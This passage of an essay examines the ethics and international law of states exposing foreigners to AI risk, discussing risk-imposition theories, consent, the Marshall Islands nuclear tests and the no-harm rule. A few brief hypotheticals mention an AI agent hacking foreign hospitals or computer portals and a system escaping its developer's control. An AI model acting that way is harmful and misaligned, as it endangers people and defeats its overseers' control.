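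The positions disagree more clearly when the government is choosing whom to help. Suppose it can afford only one of two safety programmes. One would cut each American's risk by a full percentage point and save 3.4 million lives. The other would cut everyone else's by half a point and save 39.5 million. The numbers are the same as before, but neither choice harms anyone. A cosmopolitan who wanted to save the most lives would fund the programme for foreigners. Miller allows a government to give compatriots extra weight here, though he doesn't specify how much in his summary. To favour the American programme, the government would have to give each American life about 12 times the weight of a foreign one. That seems very high, since McMahan thinks the relationship between compatriots is weaker than the one between parent and child. But his comparison doesn't rule it out, because many people would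 let a parent save her own child over a dozen strangers.

Statists say less about this choice than one might expect. Nagel's humanitarian duties are owed to everyone at risk, and the special duties he assigns to fellow citizens concern inequality. Rawls's duty of assistance aims to build decent institutions, which many of the 7.9 billion already have. Defending the American programme requires another argument, perhaps that citizens paid for it.

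Goodin's answer would depend on whether other governments could run the second programme themselves. If they could, the United States should probably fund its own programme and leave the second to them. If they couldn't, perhaps because the danger came from models in American laboratories, the United States would be responsible for the foreigners too, and 39.5 million lives would be very hard to outweigh.

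The table below shows what each position allows in AI policy, provided the policy doesn't break some other promise or agreement.

| Position | What it permits | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| **Nationalism** | Spending most of the AI safety budget at home, and giving compatriots extra weight when protecting people from other countries' AI | Violating foreigners' basic rights through a government AI project, however much compatriots would gain |
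| **Statism** | Limiting inequality from AI only among citizens, and ending assistance once a poorer society can sustain decent institutions | Violating human rights abroad, or ignoring extreme need there because the people affected aren't citizens |
| **Assigned responsibility** | Concentrating on citizens' safety while other governments can protect their own people | Harming people abroad with AI, or strongly favouring citizens over people whom no other government can protect |
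| **Cosmopolitanism** | Looking after citizens first where this arrangement serves everyone's interests | Counting a foreigner's death from AI for less than a citizen's and, for global egalitarians, rules that keep AI's gains in rich countries at the expense of the world's worst-off |

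## Exposing people abroad to risk without their consent

A government can wrong people abroad by endangering them, even if they never come to harm. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you and two relatives are in a taxi that reaches a canal just as the bridge starts to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills all three of you. Häggström's driver asks first, and any sane passenger refuses. Suppose instead that he jumps the gap while you are all asleep, and lands safely. You are no worse off and may never find out, but most people would still say he had no right to do it.

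One explanation is that the risk was itself a harm. That is hard to believe when the passengers slept through it and their lives went on as before. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* notes that this explanation would also have large legal consequences. Tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, requires a foreseeable loss or harm, so if a mere risk counted as a harm, many more actions would call for compensation. The other explanation is that you can wrong someone without harming her. On a view the article attributes to the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who wrote "Risking and Wronging" (2015), you wrong someone when you don't treat her as a person to whom you owe a justification. On this view, the driver wronged his passengers by gambling with their lives as if he didn't have to justify it to them.

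Exposing someone to risk can't always be wrong, because even a careful driver slightly endangers each pedestrian she passes. Philosophers have tried to distinguish acceptable risks from wrongful ones by adding up expected harms and benefits, by giving people a right not to be endangered, and by asking what each person could reasonably reject beforehand.

We can compare these approaches using an invented case. A government approves an AI project with a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, a 50 per cent chance of curing the major diseases, and a 49 per cent chance of achieving nothing. The expected death toll is 82 million, of which about 79 million would be abroad if the country has 340 million people.

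The 1 per cent is not an estimate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that human estimates diverge widely. It also surveyed 241 language models about the risk. Their median answer was 10 per cent, which is evidence of how the models answer, not of how large the risk is.

### Adding up the harm

On the simplest account, a risk is acceptable if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses a count of about 170,000 deaths a day, and at that rate 82 million people already die about every 16 months. But a cure only postpones death, so it makes more sense to count years of life.

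Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

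The invented project looks good by this method. A 1 per cent chance of losing 40 years is an expected loss of 0.4 years for each person. A 50 per cent chance of cures makes up for that if the cures would add more than 0.8 years, or about ten months, to the average life. If they would add five years, each person's expected gain is 2.5 years, against the expected loss of 0.4.

Bostrom also asks whether to wait while researchers make the system safer. In his model, the average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during a year's delay. If the risk from the system is only 1 per cent, a year's delay isn't worthwhile even if it would remove that risk. But this result depends on the 1,400-year figure. If the cures add only five years and may not arrive at all, people lose much less by missing them, and waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about a seventh.

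The project's purpose also matters a great deal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who can build transformative AI that makes everyone richer but may cause immediate extinction. Under some common assumptions about how quickly extra consumption loses value, the planner should accept almost no risk of extinction, because people who are already comfortable gain little from being ten times richer and lose everything if they die. So the argument from expected benefits is much stronger for a project that cures fatal diseases than for one that makes software cheaper.

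Governments that decide policy by adding up harms face two problems. One is that small risks accumulate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 per cent risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström, discussing this view, warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. At 1 per cent each, it would reach that point after 69 releases.

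A total also doesn't show who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. Suppose the cures go only to the country's own citizens. The expected gains still exceed the expected losses if the cures add more than about 19 years to each citizen's life, even though the other 7.9 billion people bear the risk without benefiting. A government that counted everyone's years equally could therefore approve a project that was bad for 96 per cent of the people it endangered.

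### A right not to be endangered

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick began from individual rights and asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. If any chance counts, nobody may drive. If only chances above some threshold count, he couldn't see how a theory of natural rights could set that threshold in a principled way, since under such a theory even stealing a penny violates someone's rights.

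Nozick considered letting people impose risks on others as long as they compensate anyone they injure. He saw that this would leave many people uncompensated for their fear of being injured. If anyone may break your arm as long as they pay you for it, you will worry about it even if your arm is never broken. He concluded that some acts should be forbidden even to people willing to pay compensation.

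A 1 per cent chance of death is roughly an American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident, so a risk threshold just high enough to let people drive to work would rule it out. Compensating people afterwards doesn't help either, because extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive the money. The government could compensate them only in advance, for instance by guaranteeing them a share of any cures the project produces.

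However, Americans do accept that much risk from roads, spread over a lifetime. In a 2003 article, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right gives way when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the person's own advantage. On this account, Americans may reasonably accept the risk from roads because drivers endanger one another and all benefit from being able to travel. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Hansson added that everyone exposed to a risk must have as much influence over it as they can all have without losing the benefits.

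On Hansson's account, the project clearly wrongs people abroad if only citizens get the cures. If everyone gets them, the exposure may work to a Bolivian's advantage, but it still isn't much like the roads, because Bolivia doesn't expose Americans to any comparable danger and Bolivians have no influence over whether the project goes ahead. Hansson's account would require the government to give them some influence.

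### What each person could reject

T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, held that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. On this view, called contractualism, we compare individuals' objections one at a time and don't add them together, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one person's death.

Contractualists disagree about when to compare people's objections. According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Scanlon originally took the ex post view, which looks at how things would foreseeably turn out for different people. On the ex ante view, people object on the basis of their prospects beforehand, so your objection to a harm weighs less if the harm is less likely to happen to you.

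Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with an example. A virus will kill a million children unless the government mass-produces one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second leaves 999 of every 1,000 children completely healthy but doesn't work for the other one, so about 1,000 children die. On the ex post view, the government should choose the first vaccine, because dying is worse than limping. On the ex ante view, it should choose the second, because every child has better prospects with it, and parents choosing for a single child would probably choose it too.

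Both views have drawbacks. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) argues that the ex post view makes most public policy hard to justify, since almost any large programme will kill somebody, while the ex ante view may be no different from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that the ex ante view fits many, but perhaps not all, intuitions about risk.

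The two views are closer in the AI case than in the vaccine case. With the second vaccine, each child has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, but some child will almost certainly die. With the AI project, either everyone dies or nobody does, so the chance that anyone will die is the same 1 per cent that each person faces. The views would diverge if the project were certain to kill 82 million people, about 1 per cent of humanity, at random. Bostrom's model doesn't distinguish these cases. He notes that his probability of extinction could also stand for the share of humanity that dies.

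On the ex ante view, it is hard for anyone to reject the project if everyone would get the cures, the figures are right and there is no safer way to get the same benefits. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch. Since people in poor countries tend to have fewer years left than people in rich ones, many Bolivians might have more reason than Americans to want the project, if the cures reached their hospitals.

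If the cures wouldn't reach them, Bolivians have an obvious objection to bearing the risk, but contractualism doesn't easily support it. Suppose an American has a cancer that will kill her unless the project succeeds. Cancelling it takes away her 50 per cent chance of survival, while approving it exposes a healthy Bolivian to only a 1 per cent chance of death. If we simply compare the two losses, hers is 50 times greater, and it makes no difference that 7.9 billion other people have the same objection as the Bolivian. To protect the Bolivian, a contractualist has to say that being endangered for someone else's benefit gives a person a much stronger objection than missing a benefit does. That is plausible, since nobody thinks a dying patient may take a stranger's kidney, but the argument then relies largely on a right against harm.

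### Who could consent

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. The comparison helps explain why a large risk can be worth taking, but surgeons need their patients' consent. A surgeon who performs a heart operation that her patient refused has wronged him, even if the odds were good and he recovers. Similarly, if the people who bear a risk would also benefit from it, the government isn't using them for somebody else's good, but the benefit doesn't give the government permission to impose the risk.

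In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He also doubts that most people want to risk extinction for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects that if they were asked how much risk they would accept, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. This is a guess, but Bostrom's model leaves out some things people might well care about, including future generations.

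Bostrom could answer that he was working out what is good for people alive today, which is useful to know no matter who makes the decision. He writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that determining the best timing overall would require considering other important factors. Read that way, the paper gives people a reason to consent but doesn't show that a government may go ahead without asking them.

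In a 2025 article, Häggström reports Hansson's argument that giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, while anything less isn't informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Häggström accepts this and asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. But a majority can't consent on behalf of the people it outvotes, any more than two passengers in the taxi can consent for the third. The case for a vote is instead that it gives everyone an equal say in a decision that nobody can make alone.

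No such vote exists. American voters could in principle elect a president who promised to stop the project or speed it up, but they make up about 3 per cent of the people it would endanger.

Many democratic theorists think that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of this principle's appeal to its simplicity. It is less simple to apply. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Goodin argued roughly as follows:

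1. Who is affected by a decision depends on what the voters decide.
2. What they decide depends on who can vote and which options they can choose from.
3. So we can't use the decision's actual effects to determine who may vote on it.
4. We should therefore include everyone whom any option that might come up could affect.
5. On almost any question, that is almost everyone in the world.

Most people would take this conclusion as an objection to the principle. Americans deciding whether to fund a local library could in theory vote to spend the money on invading Canada, but that hardly entitles Canadians to vote on the library. Goodin was more willing to accept the conclusion. Since a worldwide vote on everything is impractical, he treated limits on what a state may do to outsiders as a second-best alternative.

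There are other ways to narrow the principle. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that its supporters haven't specified what is wrong with being affected. A Bolivian café loses money when its customers go elsewhere, but it has no right to vote on where they eat. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* ties inclusion to people's essential interests in developing and governing themselves, which would exclude the café. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss giving more weight to the votes of people a decision affects more.

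None of these changes would exclude people abroad from a decision about the AI project. Staying alive is an essential interest if anything is, and the project would put a Bolivian's life at risk as much as an American's, so their weighted votes would be equal. The objection that the principle would let everyone vote on everything counts against a global referendum on OpenAI's testing procedures, but it is a poor reason to exclude people abroad, who make up 96 per cent of those whose lives are at stake.

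The practical difficulties are more serious. Billions of people live under governments that don't hold free elections, and few voters anywhere know much about AI. A vote of governments at the United Nations would be easier to organise, but the Chinese government would vote on behalf of 1.4 billion people who never chose it. Such a vote would still protect people abroad more than leaving the decision to the US government, though it wouldn't amount to their consent.

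### Building, funding, licensing and failing to regulate

So far, the government has only approved the project. If a government laboratory builds the system, the government itself endangers everyone and has to justify this to them, just as the taxi driver does. If a private company builds it, the government's responsibility depends on what it contributed, what it knew and what it could have prevented.

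A government that funds the company helps to create the danger. Its responsibility is greater if the project couldn't have gone ahead without the money, and if officials knew about the risk when they paid. The government can also attach conditions to a grant. If it could have required tests that would halve the risk, preventing 41 million expected deaths, and didn't, it is responsible for that omission.

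A licence is harder to classify. The government removes a legal obstacle but doesn't build or pay for anything. In *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call this enabling harm, which they distinguish from both doing harm and merely allowing it. By granting a licence, the government also tells the company that it has looked at the danger and accepts it. That makes the government more responsible than if it had never heard of the project, especially if it also shields the company from liability for accidents.

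Failing to regulate seems the least serious, since the government has done nothing at all. Governments fail to prevent countless harms, and nobody thinks they are to blame for every one. But a host government doesn't merely stand by. It claims sole authority over its territory, so Bolivia may not send inspectors into a laboratory in California or switch off its computers. If the US government stops everyone else from dealing with a danger, it can't excuse itself by saying that the danger is the company's business. Its position is closer to that of a landlord who has the only key to the boiler room than to that of a passer-by. (International law has its own test of what a state must do here, known as due diligence.)

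These distinctions matter more on some of the three accounts than on others. Someone who only adds up harms asks what difference the government made. If the company would have moved abroad and built an equally dangerous system there, refusing a licence would have saved nobody. The "better us than them" argument relies on this kind of reasoning. On a rights view, endangering people yourself is worse than letting others do it, even if the result is the same. A contractualist would ask whether people could reasonably reject a rule that lets governments ignore dangers that only those governments can control. It seems clear that they could, because inspecting a laboratory is a very small burden compared with a 1 per cent chance of everyone's death.

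### The Marshall Islands

The United States has exposed people abroad to serious risks before, for what it said was the benefit of the whole world. Between 1946 and 1958 it tested 67 nuclear weapons at Bikini and Enewetak atolls in the Marshall Islands. It governed the islands from 1947 as a United Nations trustee, but the Marshallese had no vote in American elections. The government, not a company, carried out the tests, so there was no doubt about who was responsible.

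In February 1946 the American military governor asked Bikini's 167 inhabitants to leave their atoll for the good of mankind and to end all wars. Their leader agreed, but the islanders expected to return soon and could hardly refuse the navy, so this falls well short of informed consent. In March 1954 a nuclear test about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb spread fallout over the people of Rongelap and Utrik. The Americans had not evacuated them beforehand and did so only two or three days later.

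The next month, Marshallese leaders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests. The UN's Trusteeship Council urged the United States to take precautions, and the tests continued for another four years. The islanders got a hearing without gaining any control over the decision.

Kedi, a Marshallese politician, testified to the US House of Representatives that American researchers studied the bodies of islanders exposed to radiation in a secret programme, Project 4.1, without the islanders' knowledge or consent. He quoted an American official who thought it would be "very interesting" to measure radiation in people living on contaminated land, and who said the islanders were "more like us than the mice". This is a clear example of failing to treat people as owed a justification.

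Adding up expected harms doesn't clearly show that the tests were wrong. A team led by Steven Simon of the US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2010 that the fallout would eventually cause about 170 extra cancers among some 25,000 Marshallese. Exile and the loss of land were serious harms too, but if the tests made a nuclear war even slightly less likely, as their defenders claimed, that benefit might outweigh the harms. The tests are harder to defend on the ex ante view. The people of Rongelap bore a far greater risk than almost anyone else, but gained no more than anyone else from any increase in world peace. They could reasonably reject a rule that allowed this, especially since the Americans could have moved them to safety first.

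The rights view with compensation depends on victims being paid. In 1986 the United States provided a $150 million fund under an agreement with the Marshall Islands that also set up a tribunal to decide claims. Briscoe (2025) reports that the tribunal awarded over $91 million for personal injuries and $2.3 billion for property damage, together about 16 times the fund. The fund ran out by 2009, leaving many claims unpaid. RNZ's *Nuke compensation payments in Marshalls this week* (2004) reports that more than 1,700 people with radiation-related illnesses were still waiting for nearly $15 million, when the fund had about $5 million left.

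The gap between compensation awarded and compensation paid was widest for land. The Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal awarded $563 million to the people of Bikini and $385 million to the people of Enewetak. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Supreme Court: No review of award for US nuclear weapons tests*, it could pay Bikini only about $2.3 million and Enewetak $1.6 million, less than half of one per cent of each award.

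The islanders also received money beyond these awards. The U.S. Code sets out separate payments from the fund's proceeds, including $75 million for Bikini and $48.75 million for Enewetak. The Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress* cites estimates that the United States spent over $500 million on compensation and related assistance between 1954 and 2004. That is a large sum for such a small population, but much less than the tribunal thought the islanders were due.

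*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't show why victims of socially beneficial risks should be compensated for the harm they eventually suffer. If nobody could reasonably have rejected the risk beforehand, those who turn out to be unlucky seem to have no complaint left. This problem doesn't arise for the Marshallese, because they could reasonably have rejected the tests. But suppose the Americans had taken every precaution and the tests had been justified. Most people would still think the United States owed something to a child who got thyroid cancer. Suikkanen's proposal to count both the risks people live under and the harms they actually suffer would fit this judgement better.

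The case also shows how little a promise of compensation may be worth when the government that caused the damage decides how much to pay. The 1986 agreement was written as a final settlement that no court could review, and in 2010 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the islanders' case. The agreement still let Marshallese officials ask for more money if circumstances changed. When they did so in 2000, they had to petition the US Congress, which Marshallese voters do not help elect.

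## What international law requires of states whose activities endanger others

The Marshall Islands had an agreement with the United States about nuclear tests. Most countries have no such agreement with the United States or China about the dangers of AI, so their legal position depends on the general rules of international law. Those rules come from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from custom, which binds every state. Custom forms when states generally act a certain way because they think the law requires it. The most relevant customary rule, often called the no-harm rule, grew out of disputes about smoke and naval mines.

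### The no-harm rule

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that a state may not use its territory, or let anyone else use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. Although the smelter was privately owned, Canada had to pay for damage and make sure the smelter limited its emissions.

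In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, never found out who had laid the mines. In its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, it held Albania responsible anyway, because the Albanian government must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. The court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

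This principle could cover hacking as well as fumes, but a state's responsibility depends on what its government knew. If American officials learned that an AI agent in California was breaking into a Bolivian hospital's computers and said nothing, they would be in much the same position as Albania. In the Medicare case there is no public sign that they knew, so *Corfu Channel* alone would give Australia little basis for a complaint. The rule also gives governments a reason not to look closely at what their companies are doing.

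In its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, starts from the premise that a state's freedom to permit activities on its territory "is not unlimited". Under the articles, states should take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across their borders. They should require a licence for hazardous activities, assess the risks, and notify and consult the countries that might suffer. The articles cover a low probability of disaster as well as a high probability of lesser harm, so they would apply to a project with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe.

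The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them, which committed its members to very little (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). By July 2015 they had not led to a UN treaty, according to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*. They therefore bind states only where they restate customary international law. The core duty of prevention is part of that law, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice accepted that custom also requires an environmental impact assessment where an industrial project may do significant harm across a border.

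### The limit to physical consequences

The articles apply only to activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". An earlier draft by the International Law Commission used the same phrase but also included, in square brackets, activities that carried no such risk and caused harm anyway. The final articles omit those activities.

The Commission wrote in its commentary that it wanted the articles to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policy. Otherwise a central bank might have to notify other countries before raising interest rates. So the articles don't cover a Bolivian who loses his call-centre job to American software, or a country that loses bargaining power because it depends on foreign AI.

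The articles also exclude some more dangerous things. According to the commentary, the harm must arise from the physical nature of the activity. A stockpile of weapons is covered because it might explode by accident, but not because somebody might use the weapons in a war. By the same reasoning, the articles probably don't apply when a government allows the release of a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen, since the terrorists' decision comes between the release and any deaths. They should apply if an automated laboratory let a pathogen escape by accident, because that would be much more like the explosion.

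Copying data from a foreign portal is probably not covered, because it injures no person, property or environment. A harder case is an agent that cuts the power to a foreign hospital, causing patients to die. The harm is physical, but it began with somebody running software. Counting software as physical because computers run on electricity would leave the limit with nothing to exclude, since a central bank's computers run on electricity too. A better argument is that the danger lies in the system's tendency to act on its own, which is part of the nature of the activity. That argument would cover a system that escaped its developer's control and damaged a power grid, but nobody can be sure it is right, because the Commission wasn't thinking about such systems in 2001.

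The Commission adopted the physical limit to keep its project manageable. *Corfu Channel* sets no such limit, so customary law may cover more than the articles do. The articles protect other countries' territory and, as the Institut de Droit International (2023) points out, their ships and platforms on the high seas. They don't protect the seas or the atmosphere as such, though the law on this has since changed.

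### The climate opinion of July 2025

In 2023 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about greenhouse gases. The court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025 (United Nations, 2025). Benvenisti found support in this opinion for his idea that governments are trustees of humanity. The opinion is advisory and therefore not binding, but it interprets law that is, and governments and courts will take it seriously.

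The court rejected several states' argument that the no-harm rule was meant for cases like the Trail smelter, with one source of pollution and one injured neighbour, and didn't fit a problem to which everyone contributes. Jutta Brunnée, a law professor at the University of Toronto, explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that the duty is "not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm" and covers the climate system as a whole. A state can't excuse itself by arguing that its own emissions are a tiny share of the total.

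A state can also break the rule before anyone suffers. Brunnée notes that some of the court's earlier judgments had seemed to require actual harm, but in this opinion the court says that failing to take appropriate action may be unlawful "whether that act causes harm or not". A country needs to prove harm only if it wants compensation. Similarly, the taxi passengers in the previous section could complain about the jump even though the driver landed safely.

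The rule requires due diligence, which means taking all reasonable measures to prevent harm, but not guaranteeing that none occurs. What is reasonable depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be, and on what the state can do. A rich country with capable regulators has to do more than a poor one, an approach that resembles Parfit's idea of dividing a common aim by capacity. For climate change, the court called the standard "stringent" and said that states must do their utmost. They must actively look for scientific information, and they breach the duty if they ignore "plausible indications of potential risks". This removes much of the advantage that *Corfu Channel* gave to governments that avoided learning about risks.

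These duties are part of customary international law, so leaving a treaty doesn't end them. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, gives the example of the United States, which is still bound by them after withdrawing from the Paris Agreement on climate change.

Finally, the court held that states owe these duties *erga omnes* ("towards all"). This means any state can complain about a breach, whereas usually only the injured state can complain when an ordinary obligation is broken. Fiji could therefore object to a country's failure to control its emissions without first showing how much of the sea-level rise around Fiji that country had caused.

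### From carbon to code

The opinion applies directly to one part of AI policy, the data centres that train and run AI. These use enormous amounts of electricity, and a government has to exercise due diligence over the resulting emissions as it would over those of a steelworks. It is harder to say whether the same standard covers what the AI does.

In the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen finds no agreement among states on how due diligence applies to the neighbouring field of hacking. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an unofficial but influential guide to the law of cyber operations, recognises only a modest duty. It applies only when a government knows about an operation and the harm is fairly serious, and it doesn't require governments to monitor networks or prevent attacks in general. Under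 the climate standard, by contrast, a government would have to supervise private companies' systems, look for risks it didn't know about and warn other countries in advance.

Jensen worries that some states will try to apply the climate standard to cyberspace. He thinks a duty to give notice of risky operations would probably have prohibited the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme and much ordinary espionage. He is hardly neutral about this, but he is probably right about present law. Custom depends on what states do and accept, and states that constantly hack one another are unlikely to have accepted a duty to give notice first.

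The opinion still has some bearing on AI catastrophes. States have reason to want a weak rule on hacking because they do it themselves and expect to continue, but no government claims a similar freedom to let its companies start pandemics. An escaped pathogen would also be much closer to environmental harm than stolen data is, especially since the court said in 1996 that the environment includes human living space and health.

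But the court made the standard stringent because climate science is settled enough for nearly every government to have endorsed it. Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Under the court's test, the severity of the harm would raise the standard, but this uncertainty would lower it. A government would struggle to justify refusing even to assess a model that its own scientists thought might help to make a pathogen. It is much less clear that due diligence would require it to halt the model's development, let alone all research on similar models.

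### Private companies

The smoke in the Trail Smelter case came from a company, and most harm from advanced AI would too. International law has two ways of holding a government responsible for harm that a company causes.

One approach is to treat the act as the government's own. In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted a second set of articles, on state responsibility, under which the conduct of a state organ, such as an army or a ministry, is the conduct of the state. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that this makes attribution easy when a state organ uses an AI system, because it doesn't matter what carried out the individual action. If the US Air Force had been running the agent that entered the Medicare portal, Australia could have treated the intrusion as an act of the United States without having to show that any officer intended it.

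A private company's acts count as the state's only in special cases, for instance if the state directs or controls them. The International Court of Justice applied this test strictly in 1986. It found that the United States had financed, armed and trained the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but didn't attribute the rebels' own abuses to the United States, because there was no proof that the United States had controlled those operations. A research grant to an AI company gives a state far less control than the test requires. The law is more lenient here than most people, who think a government that knowingly pays for something dangerous shares the moral blame.

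The other way is to hold the government responsible for its own failure to regulate. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) explains that there is then no need to attribute the company's conduct to the state. In the climate opinion, the court said that a state may be responsible if it hasn't adopted the laws and measures needed to limit private emissions. The state must also enforce the laws it passes.

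Due diligence seems the more promising approach for AI, but it is only a standard for judging how well a state has carried out some other duty. To argue that the United States had broken international law by being careless with OpenAI, Australia would have to identify a duty, such as the duty to prevent significant harm across borders, and show that it covered the harm in question. The earlier doubts about data, software and physical consequences would then apply here too.

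### An argument from precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, think that international law already contains the duty that AI policy needs. They rely on human rights and on the precautionary principle. In its best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, the principle says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, states shall not use scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

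1. AI might cause human extinction, though nobody knows how likely this is.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it covers threats to human life as well as to the environment.
3. It requires states to act against such threats, and doesn't merely allow them to.
4. The right to life also requires states to protect people from uncertain threats, including those that private companies create.
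5. This protection extends to people in other countries.
6. So states must regulate the development of AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

Druzin and colleagues support the first step by saying that experts generally agree the risk isn't zero. That is too weak, because hardly any risk is exactly zero. International courts have asked for "plausible indications" of a risk. Warnings from leading researchers and developers probably meet that test, though some experts would disagree. The argument can therefore still work if its premise is that such indications exist.

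The second step is more doubtful. Treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety all use some form of precaution, so the idea has spread beyond pollution. But Druzin and colleagues cite contrary authorities in their own footnotes. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. A year later the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote that in general international law it applied only to the environment. The climate opinion has since strengthened the principle's status by treating precaution as part of due diligence, but it did little to extend the principle's scope, because the court was discussing the duty to protect the environment.

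Whether precaution requires action is also disputed. The international lawyer James Crawford thought it could mean only that regulation is *justified* before the evidence is clear. At the other extreme, it might shift the burden of proof to AI developers, who would have to show that their products were safe. Druzin and colleagues find this logical, since developers know most about their own systems, but concede that it has too little international support. The International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. The courts have accepted a position in between, which amounts to a duty not to ignore a plausible risk.

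Some critics think even this would go too far for AI. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that the benefits of AI are certain and the risk of extinction is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that the Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way of achieving a given level of safety, which doesn't require the benefits to exceed the costs. They add that Cass Sunstein, the precautionary principle's best-known critic, accepts it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. These are good replies to the charge that precaution is irrational, but they don't show that states have accepted it as law for AI.

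The weaker reading of precaution may be more useful to people abroad. Under trade law, a government that restricts a product to protect health may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. Australia could use this to defend a ban on a risky American model, although the ban wouldn't stop a pandemic started elsewhere with the model's help from reaching Australia.

The fourth step has decent legal authority behind it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that they can break this duty even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to a rubbish tip and a reservoir near people's homes, but those cases involved methane and floodwater, whose dangers are well understood, unlike those of superintelligence. In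 2022 the Committee decided a complaint against Australia by Torres Strait Islanders about rising seas. It considered threats 10 to 15 years away and found that Australia had violated some of the islanders' rights, but it found no violation of their right to life.

China has signed the treaty but never ratified it, and the United States has ratified it but has long maintained that it protects only people on American territory. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is part of customary international law as well as treaty law. That is surely true of the ban on arbitrary killing, but it is harder to show that custom includes a detailed duty to regulate uncertain risks.

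The fifth step matters most for people abroad, and courts disagree about it. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people outside its territory if the damage comes from activities on its territory or under its control. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), six young people in Portugal brought a claim over greenhouse gases against Portugal and 32 other states at the European Court of Human Rights. The European Convention on Human Rights requires applicants to be within a state's jurisdiction. The court accepted that emissions in one country affect people elsewhere, but held that this didn't bring the six within the other states' jurisdiction. It reasoned that otherwise a state might have human rights obligations to people almost anywhere in the world. It also rejected the claim against Portugal, because the applicants hadn't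 tried the Portuguese courts first.

A patient in La Paz endangered by an American or British model is in much the same position as a Portuguese teenager endangered by German emissions. The Inter-American Court might well be sympathetic to her, but it can't hear her case against the United States, which never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. The European court does have authority over Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but its decision in *Duarte Agostinho* would be an obstacle to her claim. Judges are understandably reluctant to hear claims from eight billion people. Still, it is strange that someone can lose her claim to protection because the danger is so great that it threatens everyone else too.

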